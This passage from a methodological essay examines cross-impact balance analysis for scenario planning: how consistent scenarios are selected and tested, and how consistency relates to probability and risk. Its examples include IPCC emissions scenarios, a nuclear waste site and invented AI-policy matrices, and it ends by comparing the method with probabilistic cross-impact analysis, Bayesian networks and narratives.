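They then test how easily a disturbance could move the world between these four scenarios. Starting from a consistent scenario, the program tries every combination of states whose scores are within 3 points of the chosen ones, and runs succession from each. If succession leads to another consistent scenario, the two count as one. This merges the four scenarios into two, one with a stagnant economy and nationalist trade policies and one with moderate growth and freer trade. Because the region can shift the scores at world level by at most 2 points, it can't push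 the world from one to the other. The two scenarios can therefore serve as the states of a single "world" descriptor in the national study.

The simplified matrix gave 15 consistent scenarios, and the full one gave 20, or 18 after the same merging. Most scenarios appeared in both, and those that disappeared had small weights, but the weights of the others changed considerably. In the stagnant world, the share of starting points leading to one national and regional outcome rose from 43 to 64 per cent.

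For AI, the saving depends on assumptions that may be false. Suppose a study has five worldwide descriptors and four each for the US, the EU and China, all with three states. A single matrix needs 2,448 scores. Omitting direct influences between the three jurisdictions removes 864 of them, but then the Chinese government can react to the US government only through a worldwide descriptor such as international rivalry. If the study also omits the jurisdictions' influence on the worldwide descriptors, it needs 540 fewer scores, but American policy then can't affect the most advanced AI in the model, even though American companies build much of it.

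Kemp-Benedict and colleagues suggest a rough test for the second assumption. Jamaica can take global economic scenarios as given because neither it nor the Caribbean Community has much influence on the world economy. Denmark is a doubtful case because it belongs to the EU, which does have such influence. A proper check requires the full matrix, which the shortcut was supposed to avoid building, so in practice people would have to judge whether the influence is weak enough.

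### Testing a policy

The same question arises for the AI scenarios of the Government Office for Science, which leave out new UK policies so that officials can take each scenario as given and ask how a proposed policy would perform in it. This is reasonable as long as the policy would hardly change the scenario. Britain may have little influence on how fast the leading models improve, but its liability law and public procurement can affect how widely British organisations use them. The office also notes that the right intervention could make better futures possible.

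In CIB, an analyst can instead fix the policy in one state and recompute everything else. In his book, Weimer-Jehle calls this intervention analysis and applies it to a water supply. He first finds the consistent scenarios without any intervention, then finds them again with an intervention at one descriptor or another.

Fixing a policy in advance is different from selecting the scenarios that contain it from the finished list. The invented AI matrix without lobbying has no consistent scenarios to select from. But if the government keeps regulation "strict" whatever the pressure, only the other three descriptors have to pass the consistency test. The only combination that passes is slow progress, narrow deployment and rare incidents. With regulation fixed at "light", the only one is fast progress, wide deployment and frequent incidents.

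These two results are the same with and without lobbying, because lobbying influences only regulation, which is now fixed. The experts can therefore test the law without first agreeing on how businesses would respond politically. They still need to consider whether the government could keep the law in place, and the fixed descriptor's margin gives some indication. Without lobbying, strict regulation has a margin of −2, because rare incidents encourage the government to relax the rules. With lobbying, it has a margin of +2, because narrow deployment leaves few businesses that depend on AI and would lobby against strict rules.

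A larger matrix may have several consistent scenarios after the policy is fixed. Officials then have to decide whether incidents should be rare in at least one of them or in all of them. Simon and Wojtczak study the same two questions for games, asking whether given choices by some players fit at least one equilibrium or every equilibrium. A minister who promises that a law will prevent incidents has to check every scenario, and even that check covers only the futures the matrix can represent.

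Policies can also work against each other. Suppose the government keeps the rules strict but subsidises AI heavily enough to hold deployment at "wide". In the invented matrix, progress is still slow, but incidents are now frequent, because the effect of wide deployment outweighs that of the rules. Wide deployment would also score 10 points below narrow deployment, a larger gap than any in the six-step cycle, so the subsidy would have to overcome strong resistance from customers and regulators.

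## Choosing a small set from the consistent scenarios

A planner can work with perhaps four or five scenarios, but the program may find none or far too many to read. Weimer-Jehle and colleagues reviewed 16 energy studies that combined written scenarios with numerical models, some of them using cross-impact balance (CIB) analysis. One CIB study had five scenarios and described two in detail, and another had 25 and described four. A third, on Germany's energy transition, used 1,725 scenarios for statistical analysis and also described four. When a study describes fewer than 1 per cent of its scenarios, how it chooses them can matter as much as the consistency test.

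### Letting in near misses

If too few scenarios pass, the analyst can accept scenarios with a small shortfall. This assumes that the scores are too rough for a small shortfall to mean much, as is often true. Suppose seven descriptors influence a target, and each score has an independent error with a standard deviation of half a point. The error in the gap between the total scores of two of the target's states then has a standard deviation of about 1.9 points, so a shortfall of 1 or 2 points is weak evidence against a scenario.

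But the same tolerance can be loose for one descriptor and strict for another. In the invented AI matrix without lobbying, a tolerance of 2 points admits four scenarios. If every score for an influence on regulation is doubled, the experts' judgements remain equivalent, but two of the four scenarios now fall short by 4 points and are excluded. Kemp-Benedict and colleagues, who use thresholds for a different purpose, deal with this by multiplying a descriptor's threshold by the same number as its scores.

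### Eleven scenarios or three

When many scenarios are consistent, the analyst can group similar ones. In the Cascade Institute's polycrisis model, the descriptor for global governance ranges from minimal engagement through rival blocs and multilateral cooperation to "thick global governance". The institute interprets a consistent scenario as an equilibrium between global systems such as governance.

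Nine of the model's 11 consistent scenarios belong to one group, "Illiberal Decline". That doesn't make decline the most robust result, because all nine pass only on ties. A test that didn't allow ties would keep just the other two scenarios, the collapse of society and the good future.

Rejecting them all would be too strict, since a tie often means only that the matrix doesn't determine one descriptor. Reporting the nine as four scenarios, each with one descriptor left open, would be clearer. Whether to merge those four depends on the reader. Three of the nine differ only in the type of conflict, which matters a great deal to a defence ministry but hardly at all to a health ministry.

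Kemp-Benedict and colleagues group scenarios by how easily a disturbance can turn one into another, rather than by how similar they look. In their invented example, which covers trade, security and economic performance, a disturbance of 1 point moves the free-trade scenario out of its consistent state, while the mixed-trade scenario stays consistent until the disturbance reaches 3 points. At 3 points, each scenario can turn into the other, so the method groups them together. If only one of them can go into the final set, the mixed-trade scenario is the better representative because it takes a larger disturbance to change it. The analyst still chooses the size of the disturbance, and a larger one leaves the same number of scenarios or fewer.

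### Picking scenarios that differ

Another approach is to pick scenarios that are as different from each other as possible. Kemp-Benedict (2012), in *Telling better stories*, concluded that CIB would be more useful for climate scenarios if combined with techniques that ensure diversity. Four variants of the same future may all be consistent, but a plan that works in one will probably work in the others, so testing it against all four adds little.

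To measure diversity, an analyst must decide how much each difference counts. The simplest measure adds up the differences between two scenarios' scores on each factor, so a two-point difference in capability counts as much as a two-point difference in access. The British government's five scenarios from 2026 have six factors on five-point scales, so the distance between two scenarios can range from 0 to 24. The closest pair is Transformation Economy and Take-Off, at 8, and the furthest apart are Slow Burn and Take-Off, at 17. An analyst who had to drop one scenario from the closest pair might drop Take-Off, the only one in which AI outperforms experts at virtually everything.

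Coverage is a separate check of whether the set includes the important combinations. The same five scenarios include the lowest and highest scores for both international cooperation and AI capability, but the only scenario with the highest capability has the lowest cooperation. So an official who wants to know how a treaty would work in a world of extremely capable AI has no scenario to test it in.

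With nine yes-or-no questions, such as those of the Centre for Future Generations, six well-chosen scenarios are enough to include every possible pair of answers to any two questions, but five aren't. In CIB, some of those pairs will appear in no consistent scenario, so the analyst should count only the pairs that do appear in one and list the rest separately.

Maximising diversity also tends to select extremes. A moderate scenario in the middle is close to all the others, so this method drops it first, even if planners consider it the most useful.

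### Ranking by attractor weight

An analyst can also keep the scenarios with the largest attractor weights, meaning those that succession reaches from the most starting points. The idea is that a future deserves more attention if many routes lead to it. This method assumes that every starting point matters equally, including those that look nothing like the present, and that the update rule resembles how the world changes. Whether the weights can also serve as probabilities is a separate question.

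The invented world of Kemp-Benedict and colleagues has only 36 possible scenarios, few enough to check, and four of them are consistent. The table gives the weights of the four consistent scenarios if all inconsistent descriptors change at once, and if the economy always changes first, followed by trade and then security.

| Where succession ends | All move at once | Economy moves first |
|---|---|---|
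| Nationalist trade, moderate security stance, stagnation | 1 | 4 |
| Nationalist trade, alert security stance, stagnation | 4 | 4 |
| Mixed trade, relaxed security stance, moderate growth | 12 | 24 |
| Free trade, moderate security stance, moderate growth | 2 | 4 |
| A two-step cycle | 17 | 0 |

The mixed-trade scenario ranks first among the consistent ones under both rules, so its rank is fairly secure. The order of the other three isn't, because they tie under the second rule. Under the first rule, nearly half of the starting points lead to a cycle that exists only because trade and the economy change at the same time. Nationalist trade damages a growing economy while the growing economy makes trade freer, so in the next step trade is free and the economy is stagnant, and then both switch back.

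The weights also depend on how finely the analyst divides the states. Suppose the analyst splits "declining economy" into "slowly declining" and "quickly declining" and gives both the same scores. This adds nine starting points. If all descriptors move at once, three of the new points lead to the scenario with nationalist trade and an alert security stance, and the other six lead to the cycle. The scenario's share of starting points rises from 11 to 16 per cent, and the leading scenario's share falls from 33 to 27 per cent, even though the analyst's judgements are unchanged.

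Low weight is an especially bad reason to drop a catastrophic scenario. If only a few starting points lead to it, it is worth checking whether the present is one of them.

### The test of the IPCC's scenarios

The best evidence that CIB finds futures that intuition misses comes from climate research. In 2000 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change published its *Special Report on Emissions Scenarios*, which climate researchers used for years. A team wrote four storylines about the 21st century, each covering population, society, the economy, technology, the environment and policy, and modellers turned them into 40 emissions scenarios.

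The IPCC called every family of scenarios "equally sound" because each scenario fitted the storyline of its family. But a scenario can fit its storyline even if parts of the storyline work against each other. CIB can test for such conflicts within the storyline.

Schweizer and Kriegler (2012), in *Improving environmental change research with systematic techniques for qualitative scenarios*, scored the storylines for consistency, built a very large number of other combinations from the same kinds of assumptions, and ranked them all. The four main storylines varied widely in consistency, and the published set contained too few futures with highly carbon-intensive development.

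Vanessa Schweizer first did this analysis for her doctoral dissertation. In *Link Foundation 2008-2010 Energy Fellowship Report*, she explains that the scores were uneven because some of the IPCC's scenarios described self-reinforcing trends, while others described unstable, transitional conditions. She concluded that the scenarios were not equally plausible as descriptions of the long term.

She also changed some of the judgements to see which results held. Highly carbon-intensive futures, some with emissions that might exceed anything in the IPCC's set, remained perfectly consistent. The A1T scenarios, which had the lowest carbon dioxide emissions, became much more consistent when she strengthened the influence of global environmental policy on clean and efficient energy. She recommended making energy and emissions policies explicit factors in future scenario work.

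This result is stronger than finding a few extra combinations, which any program that lists them all would do. The missing type mattered for policy, because a government that plans only for moderate emissions may build its sea walls too low. In their review, Weimer-Jehle and colleagues cite two further comparisons and conclude that CIB seems to generate futures that intuitive methods overlook. However, three case studies are not many, and Weimer-Jehle invented the method.

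CIB can also help narrow a set of scenarios. The same review describes a study of steel production in Germany and China in which simply combining the factors would have led to misleading conclusions, and CIB cut the combinations to a meaningful range. According to the review, Schweizer argued in a 2020 article about her experience with climate scenarios that intuition can miss important futures when the stakes are high, and that CIB helps restrain wishful thinking. CIB can do this only if the experts keep their wishes out of the scores.

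### Consistency and later events

These comparisons are only between sets of scenarios. Systematic checks of CIB scenarios against later events seem to be missing from the literature.

The closest thing to one is Schweizer's remark that her result had anticipated observations of global emissions tracking the highest rates the IPCC considered. The studies she cites for those observations appeared between 2006 and 2008, before she completed her doctorate in May 2010. The agreement is encouraging, but it isn't an advance prediction, and a few years of emissions can't establish which path the century will follow.

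By contrast, *Future Coal Production Outlooks in the IPCC Emission Scenarios* argues that the IPCC's scenarios already projected too much coal production. Some implied that China, which was mining 46 per cent of the world's coal, would increase its output eightfold over the next 90 years. That is growth of only about 2.3 per cent a year, but it is unclear where so much coal would come from.

The two findings are compatible. Cheap coal, fast growth and weak climate policy may well sustain one another, and so pass a consistency test, yet require more coal than anyone can mine. CIB would reveal this only if the matrix had a descriptor for the remaining coal and the experts scored it correctly. Electricity and chips could limit AI in the same way. An AI boom in which every factor supports the others may need more power stations than anyone can build in time.

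A team could publish its matrix and its full list of consistent scenarios, then classify the world five years later using the original state definitions. One outcome wouldn't prove much, because the world may be between two consistent scenarios at the time. But with dozens of archived matrices, researchers could check whether the world ends up in or near consistent scenarios more often than randomly chosen ones. AI would suit this test because its descriptors can change noticeably within a few years.

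### Keeping a record of what was dropped

For AI, the clearest benefit of an explicit matrix is that it separates two reasons for leaving out a future. If a scenario is inconsistent, the program can list which descriptors are out of place and by how many points. A consistent scenario that the team finds uninteresting stays on the list unless somebody decides to leave it out.

This distinction can be unclear in sets pruned by hand. The Centre for Future Generations discarded combinations for three kinds of reason in a single step, and notes that a combination often had more than one fault. When it grouped the remaining combinations, it also checked whether the differences within each group changed the scenario's policy implications. That check is sensible, but a reader who disagrees with its results can't recover the futures that were lost.

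A CIB team could publish a spreadsheet with one row for each consistent scenario and a column for the reason it was kept, merged or dropped. With 1,725 rows, most of the reasons would be rules, such as "differs from a chosen scenario in at most two descriptors". A reader who disagreed with a rule could apply a different one in an afternoon.

Such a record doesn't make the scores better. Ross and colleagues describe consistent scenarios as fixed points of a particular panel's judgement, not equilibria estimated from data. If every expert on an AI panel believes that capable systems always spread quickly, the program will reject a future in which they hardly spread, and the rejection will look like a finding. The review by Weimer-Jehle and colleagues quotes Kemp-Benedict's warning that experts' worldviews affect the results of many foresight methods, but that CIB's formalism "masked" the problem.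 It also cites a concern that a consensus score may be only a majority vote, or may reflect who has power in the group.

### Futures that contradict themselves

A consistency filter removes conditions that can't last, which are often the ones governments have to deal with. When laws change slowly, the invented AI matrix without lobbying is in inconsistent scenarios most of the time, so a set of long-term resting points could leave out the whole period when a decision would matter.

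In a commentary on the IPCC test, which the review also quotes, Kemp-Benedict writes that a scenario exercise has several aims, "of which consistency is one". A team could keep two lists, one of futures that could last and one of unstable conditions that planners should be ready for. The second list needs its own selection rule, because nearly every combination is inconsistent. Candidates could come from the steps that succession takes from today's situation, provided nobody mistakes them for a forecast. They could also come from scenarios in which only a slow-moving descriptor, such as legislation, is inconsistent with the others.

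The filter can also exclude futures that people want. Weimer-Jehle and colleagues report that discussing an inconsistent vision might have been fruitful. They suggest letting participants write down their visions without worrying about consistency, then using CIB to find the obstacles to them.

Suppose a government wants fast AI progress, wide deployment and rare incidents under light rules. In the matrix without lobbying, three of the four descriptors support this vision, but frequent incidents score 10 points more than rare ones. If the government wants strict rules instead, the gap for incidents shrinks to 6 points, but fast progress and strict rules now each score 2 points less than an alternative. The first vision needs one large change, perhaps much better safeguards. The second needs a smaller improvement in safety, plus some way to keep progress fast and to keep the rules in place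 while incidents are rare. This comparison is more useful to the government than knowing only that both visions are inconsistent.

### Testing the set

Before publishing a set, the analyst should check whether its scenarios remain consistent after small changes to the judgements behind them. In the invented matrix with lobbying, two scenarios are consistent, the boom and the standstill. If each of the matrix's twelve judgements is equally likely to stay the same, rise by a point or fall by a point, and opposite states keep opposite scores, both scenarios remain consistent in 85 per cent of cases. The figure is 58 per cent if ties don't count as passing, so an analyst who reports such a percentage should also report how the program treated ties.

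Changing scores at random tests for careless errors better than for shared beliefs. Suppose the whole panel underestimated, by one point each, how strongly fast progress, wide deployment and frequent incidents push regulators towards strict rules. Both scenarios would then fail. In the random test, all three judgements move in that direction together in only one case out of 27, so a plausible shared mistake looks unlikely. More runs wouldn't solve this problem, so the analyst has to shift related scores together deliberately, for example by raising every influence that a sceptical outsider thinks the panel has underrated.

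In Ross's study of German energy pathways, allowing for uncertainty in the matrix produced outcomes that almost never appeared with the central scores. The test should therefore also record scenarios that are consistent only in altered matrices. A scenario that is consistent in a fifth of them may deserve a place in the set.

Recoding the scale unevenly, say from 1, 2 and 3 to 1, 2 and 4, is more controversial. Ross and colleagues consider this kind of robustness test ill-defined in standard CIB because it can change which scenarios are consistent. That is a good objection if the aim is to measure a property of one fixed scenario, as theirs was. But someone choosing a set wants to know whether its members depend on an arbitrary choice of numbers, so for them such a change is useful information.

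Removing one descriptor at a time shows whether the set depends on which descriptors the team included. The table gives the results for the matrix with lobbying.

| Descriptor removed | Consistent scenarios | Smallest margin |
|---|---|---|
| None | Boom and standstill | 2 |
| AI progress | Boom and standstill | 2 |
| Deployment | None | – |
| Incidents | Boom and standstill | 4 |
| Regulation | Boom and standstill | 2 |

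Without deployment there is no lobbying, and no scenario is consistent. Removing incidents makes both scenarios look more stable, because incidents were the only influence against them. The effect is larger in the matrix without lobbying, which has no consistent scenario but gains two if the team leaves out incidents, because nothing then influences regulation. A team that had never thought of incidents would have published those two scenarios as consistent, with no sign that anything was wrong.

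The last check is to run the matrices of dissenting experts separately. Weimer-Jehle and colleagues recommend this in their review when worldviews differ, despite the extra work. Ranking scenarios by how many experts' matrices support them favours the majority, so a future that only two of 14 experts consider consistent would be left off a list of four. If those two are the only ones who have worked in a regulator's office, the team may want to include that future anyway.

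Disagreement between experts can also change what kinds of futures belong in the set. When two experts disagree about whether wide deployment hinders or helps strict regulation, one expert's matrix gives a boom and a standstill, and the other's gives only cycles. A fair selection from both matrices would contain the two stable futures and a cycle, which never settles, but a list limited to consistent scenarios would leave out the cycle.

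## Consistency, probability and risk

Treating the consistent scenarios as the probable futures and all the others as impossible can be misleading, as an invented example with two factors shows.

### Likely but inconsistent

Suppose experts see a 20 per cent chance that AI will be very capable by 2030 and an 80 per cent chance that it will be moderately capable. They see a 30 per cent chance that its safeguards will be weak. They also believe that developers take more care with very capable systems, so the chance of weak safeguards halves to 15 per cent if AI is very capable. These judgements determine the probabilities of all four scenarios.

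In cross-impact balance analysis (CIB), the same experts would say that very capable AI is a hint that safeguards are strong, and might score it +2. They might score moderately capable AI +1 as a slight hint that safeguards are weak, because it raises the chance of weak safeguards from 30 to about 34 per cent. The alternatives get the opposite scores, and safeguards have no influence on capability.

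| AI capability | Safeguards | Probability | CIB test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very capable | Strong | 17% | Consistent |
| Very capable | Weak | 3% | Inconsistent |
| Moderately capable | Weak | 27% | Consistent |
| Moderately capable | Strong | 53% | Inconsistent |

The most likely scenario fails the consistency test because the scores describe how one fact changes the odds of another but leave out the initial odds. These experts expect strong safeguards at either level of capability, and the matrix has no cell for that expectation.

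The analyst could add a descriptor with a single state that always gives strong safeguards +2 and weak ones −2. The most likely scenario then passes the consistency test, but the one with a probability of 27 per cent no longer does.

The consistency check also doesn't account for how likely outside events are. If nothing in the matrix influences whether China blockades Taiwan, "blockade" and "no blockade" both pass the check, regardless of whether the chance of a blockade is 1 or 60 per cent.

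In a large matrix, even the most likely scenario is usually improbable. Suppose each of fifteen descriptors has a 90 per cent chance of being in its favoured state, given that the previous ones are in theirs. The chance that all fifteen are in their favoured states is 0.9¹⁵, or about 21 per cent.

### Margins, weights and shares of runs

Converting a consistency margin into a probability requires a rule for how much each point changes the probability, and the experts did not choose one when they gave their scores. In the invented AI matrix with lobbying, light regulation leads strict regulation by 2 points during the boom. If each point multiplies the odds of light regulation by 1.1, its probability is 55 per cent. If each point multiplies them by 3, its probability is 90 per cent.

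In the same matrix, the boom has an attractor weight of 3 out of 16 under the usual update rule. This would amount to a 19 per cent chance only if the world were equally likely to start in any of the 16 scenarios and then followed the rule. If the analyst knows which scenario describes the present, succession leads from it to a single attractor, and the other 15 starting points are irrelevant.

The share of simulation runs that end in a given state looks even more like a probability. Ross warns that his shares, including the 2.8 per cent of runs that ended in high emissions, are frequencies among the runs, not scenario probabilities. Interpreting them as probabilities assumes that the random variation in the scores matches the real uncertainty.

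Simulations can also miss improbable scenarios. Roponen and Salo (2023), in *A probabilistic cross-impact methodology for explorative scenario analysis*, point out that such scenarios appear in only a small fraction of runs but may have serious consequences. A scenario with a probability of 1 in 10,000 has about a 5 per cent chance of appearing at least once in 500 runs.

### Why omitted scenarios matter

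Ahti Salo, Edoardo Tosoni, Juho Roponen and Derek Bunn object to using CIB for risk assessment in *Using Cross-Impact Analysis for Probabilistic Risk Assessment*. When a failure could kill people, an estimate of the risk may be too high but should not be too low, because ignoring a real danger can cost far more than an unnecessary precaution. The total risk is a sum over every scenario s:

P(harm) = Σₛ P(harm | s) × P(s)

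No term in this sum is negative, so omitting scenarios can lower the total but not raise it, unless the analyst raises other terms to compensate. The next table gives each scenario in the example an invented chance of a major accident.

| Scenario | Probability | Chance of accident | Contribution to risk (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very capable, strong safeguards | 17% | 2% | 0.34 |
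| Very capable, weak safeguards | 3% | 20% | 0.60 |
| Moderately capable, weak safeguards | 27% | 2% | 0.54 |
| Moderately capable, strong safeguards | 53% | 0.1% | 0.05 |

The total risk is about 1.5 per cent. The least likely scenario, which CIB excludes as inconsistent, contributes 39 per cent of that risk. The two consistent scenarios together contribute only 0.9 percentage points.

Salo and colleagues accept that CIB users can avoid underestimating risk if they deliberately select dangerous scenarios and allow for the ones they leave out. But they object that CIB gives users no way to check whether the allowance is large enough. In the example, an analyst might treat the two consistent scenarios as the only possible ones and scale their probabilities up to total 100 per cent. The estimated risk would then be 2.0 per cent, which happens to be too high. With other numbers it could be too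 low, and the analyst couldn't tell without estimating the missing scenarios.

They also consider the consistency test too strict. In one of Weimer-Jehle's own examples, only three of 324 scenarios pass, and Salo and colleagues construct matrices in which none do. This objection is weaker, because a matrix with no consistent scenario may correctly describe a system that never settles, like the AI matrix without lobbying. But the resulting cycle doesn't provide a risk estimate either, unless someone estimates how long each step lasts and how much harm it causes.

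### From statements to bounds on risk

The alternative proposed by Salo and colleagues keeps every scenario and calculates a range for the total risk. It has five steps:

1. The analyst lists the factors and their possible outcomes. Every combination counts as a scenario.
2. Experts or computer models estimate the harm in each scenario, if necessary as a range.
3. Experts make whatever statements they can about the probabilities of single outcomes and how these depend on one another. These can be ranges too.
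4. A program finds the lowest and highest total risk compatible with all the statements.
5. The analyst compares this range with the highest tolerable risk. If the whole range is below it, the system counts as safe. If the whole range is above it, the system counts as unsafe. Otherwise, the analyst returns to steps 2 and 3 for more information.

Experts can describe a dependency with a *cross-impact ratio*:

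C = P(a and b) / (P(a) × P(b))

This is how many times more likely a becomes if we know that b happens. A ratio of 1 means that a and b are independent. The ratio is the same in both directions, so experts need to judge each pair of outcomes only once.

In the AI example, suppose the experts still give very capable AI a 20 per cent chance and weak safeguards a 30 per cent chance, but do not say how the two are related. The probability that both occur, x per cent, could then be anything from 0 to 20 per cent, and the total risk is 1.05 + 0.161x per cent. The table shows how different statements about the ratio narrow the range.

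| What experts say about very capable AI | Ratio for weak safeguards | x | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Any possible value | 0–20% | 1.1–4.3% |
| Developers take more care with it | 0.4–0.8 | 2.4–4.8% | 1.4–1.8% |
| Safeguards can't keep up with it | 1.5–2.5 | 9–15% | 2.5–3.5% |
| Either view could be right | 0.4–2.5 | 2.4–15% | 1.4–3.5% |

Suppose the highest tolerable risk is 2 per cent, a limit chosen only for illustration. The system is safe if the experts in the second row are right and unsafe if those in the third row are. If the analyst can't decide between them, the range of risk includes the limit and the assessment needs more information. In CIB, averaging the experts' opposite scores could have cancelled out the influence, whereas here their disagreement widens the range.

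The program can also detect contradictions. In this example the ratio cannot exceed 3.33, because a ratio of 4, for instance, would give weak safeguards a probability of 120 per cent when AI is very capable. Salo and colleagues recommend calculating the permitted range before each new statement, because a mistake is hard to find later among dozens of answers.

Salo and colleagues tested the method on a nuclear waste repository at Dessel in Belgium, using nine factors and 1,152 scenarios. The risk was the probability that people would receive a radiation dose above a safety threshold. Using only the probabilities of single outcomes, they calculated an upper bound of 57.6 per cent. Adding ratios for the known dependencies reduced this only to 57.1 per cent. Also specifying that six of the factors were almost independent of one another reduced it to 42.7 per cent. They stress that these figures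 are illustrative and don't indicate how safe the site is.

The most useful statement was that several factors were almost independent of one another. This is rarely true of capability, deployment and regulation, so the range for an AI study might stay wide.

Step 2 is also harder for AI. The Dessel study could take its accident probabilities from earlier modelling of the repository, but nobody has a comparable model of AI accidents. The British government's six factors on five-point scales would require 15,625 estimates of harm, one for each combination. Salo and colleagues suggest letting the harm depend on only two or three factors, which would make the task manageable but might leave out an important combination. The upper bound is also only as reliable as the experts' statements and the list of factors.

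### False precision

A defender of CIB can reply that experts on AI have no basis for saying that weak safeguards would become 0.4 to 0.8 times as likely. They may know only that very capable AI would make developers more careful, in which case any ratio they gave would be more precise than their knowledge supports.

Roponen and Salo report that experts often struggle to give ratios that obey the laws of probability. In their example of electricity production in an imaginary country, the ratios look reasonable, but the probabilities calculated from one pair of factors add up to 1.014 instead of 1. To deal with this, their method finds scenario probabilities that fit the experts' answers as closely as possible.

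Many different sets of probabilities usually fit the experts' answers equally well. Eleven factors with three outcomes each have 177,147 scenarios, but experts can give at most 495 ratios. Roponen and Salo start their program from equal values, so its results stay close to an even spread where the experts have said nothing. A precise probability for a single scenario may therefore come partly from the program.

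The reply is much less convincing against a range. Experts who know little can give a wide range of ratios, which makes the range for the risk wide too. CIB also uses numbers, and it treats the steps between them as equal. Probability statements have a clear meaning, so researchers can compare them with what happens across many studies. It is less clear what observation would show that a +2 should have been a +1.

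This defence of CIB is therefore strongest when a team is exploring a dozen uncertain factors and doesn't yet know which ones matter. It is weak when a company or regulator has to decide whether a particular AI system is safe enough to release, because that decision depends on a judgement about the chance of harm, even if nobody writes down a number.

### Cross-impact analysis for AI companies

Koessler and Schuett (2023), in *Risk assessment at AGI companies*, included cross-impact analysis among ten techniques they suggested to companies trying to build artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that at least matches people at a wide variety of cognitive tasks. They chose the ten from more than 100 techniques, mostly taken from an international risk standard and from finance, aviation, nuclear power and biological laboratories. They "strongly recommended" some, including Delphi surveys,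 and "recommended" others. Cross-impact analysis was in the lowest group, which they only "encouraged".

Koessler and Schuett use "cross-impact analysis" mainly to mean the probabilistic form that goes back to Gordon and Helmer, in which a simulation turns experts' conditional probabilities into likely scenarios. They also allow experts to rate impacts on a scale from −3 to +3, but advise companies to try probabilities instead.

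Their software advice may not fit this. They point to a free program from the Centre for Interdisciplinary Risk and Innovation Research. If that centre is ZIRIUS, as seems likely, the program is ScenarioWizard, which doesn't use probabilities.

They suggest using cross-impact analysis before important decisions such as releasing a new model. A company could list events such as a competitor's release, a funding round or the founding of a rival firm, then test how its own release would change their probabilities. The technique suits such decisions fairly well because these events happen often enough for forecasters to learn from their mistakes.

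Koessler and Schuett are more cautious about using the technique for catastrophic risks. They found no empirical studies of its accuracy, and they warn that simulations focus on the most likely scenarios and may neglect extreme ones. The analysis can also take months, which is a long time for a company that releases several models a year.

In their review, Koessler and Schuett name no AI developer that had used cross-impact analysis. Their example of its application to AI is a survey by Kilian and colleagues, who are academic researchers. The survey's respondents didn't judge how one factor affects another. The closest company example is OpenAI's use of professional forecasters before it released GPT-4. The forecasters predicted that delaying the release would reduce competitive pressure, but Koessler and Schuett discuss this under the Delphi technique. Companies don't always publish such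 exercises, and some may have tried cross-impact analysis since 2023.

### Comparison with other methods

A *Bayesian network* is a diagram in which arrows run from each factor to the factors it directly affects. For every factor, experts give the probability of each state under every combination of states of the factors that point to it. They can therefore record that strict rules hinder the deployment of weak AI but help the deployment of powerful AI, which pairwise scores can't express. But a three-state factor influenced by three other three-state factors needs 54 probabilities.

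The arrows in a Bayesian network can't form a loop. To represent the cycle of boom, incidents and regulation, the analyst has to repeat the factors for successive periods, so that deployment in 2027 affects incidents in 2028, which affect regulation in 2029. This makes the timing explicit, but it multiplies the number of factors.

The ratios of Salo and colleagues can describe factors that vary together without influencing each other. Roponen and Salo give the example of a heat alarm and a smoke alarm, which often go off together because both respond to fire. But a ratio doesn't show whether one factor causes the other, so even if strict rules and rare incidents tend to occur together, stricter rules might not prevent incidents. CIB scores are claims about causes, so they are better suited to testing a policy, provided the claims are right.

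*EXIT* (Panula-Ontto and Piirainen, 2018) describes a program that uses judgements of direct influence to estimate how strongly each factor affects every other once indirect influences are included. The results are relative strengths, not scenarios. They could help a government choose between intervening in computing power and in deployment, but they wouldn't show which combination of states might last.

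*AI 2027*, which Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in April 2025, is a single detailed story about a fictional company that automates AI research. It has two endings, one in which the race continues and one in which development slows. A story like this can include delays, secrets and bluffs, which CIB leaves out. But every added detail makes it less likely to come true as written. If a story has 20 steps and each has a 90 per cent chance of following from the last, the whole sequence has a probability of about 12 per cent.

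| Method | Input | Feedback loops | Probabilities | Suitable AI question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIB | Scores for direct influences | Yes, but without real timing | No | Which combinations of capability, deployment and regulation could sustain themselves? |
| Probabilistic cross-impact analysis (Salo and colleagues) | Probabilities, ratios and harm in each scenario | Only as dependencies, without direction | Yes, as ranges | Could the risk of a major accident exceed a set limit? |
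| Bayesian network | Probabilities for every combination of direct causes | Only if repeated over several periods | Yes | How much does a failed safety test raise the chance of an accident? |
| EXIT | Strengths of direct influences | Traces indirect influences, but doesn't show whether a loop settles | No | Which factor has the most influence overall? |
| Morphological analysis | Judgements of which states can coexist | No | No | Which AI futures are conceivable at all? |
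| Single narrative | The writers' research and judgement | Yes, if the writers include them | Not from the story itself | What might decision-makers face from month to month? |

Analysts can also use one method to examine the results of another. For example, they could translate several moments in *AI 2027* into states of the same descriptors and run the CIB test on each. A failure could show which part of the story needs a better explanation. It wouldn't necessarily mean the story is mistaken, because a story about rapid change should contain moments that can't last.
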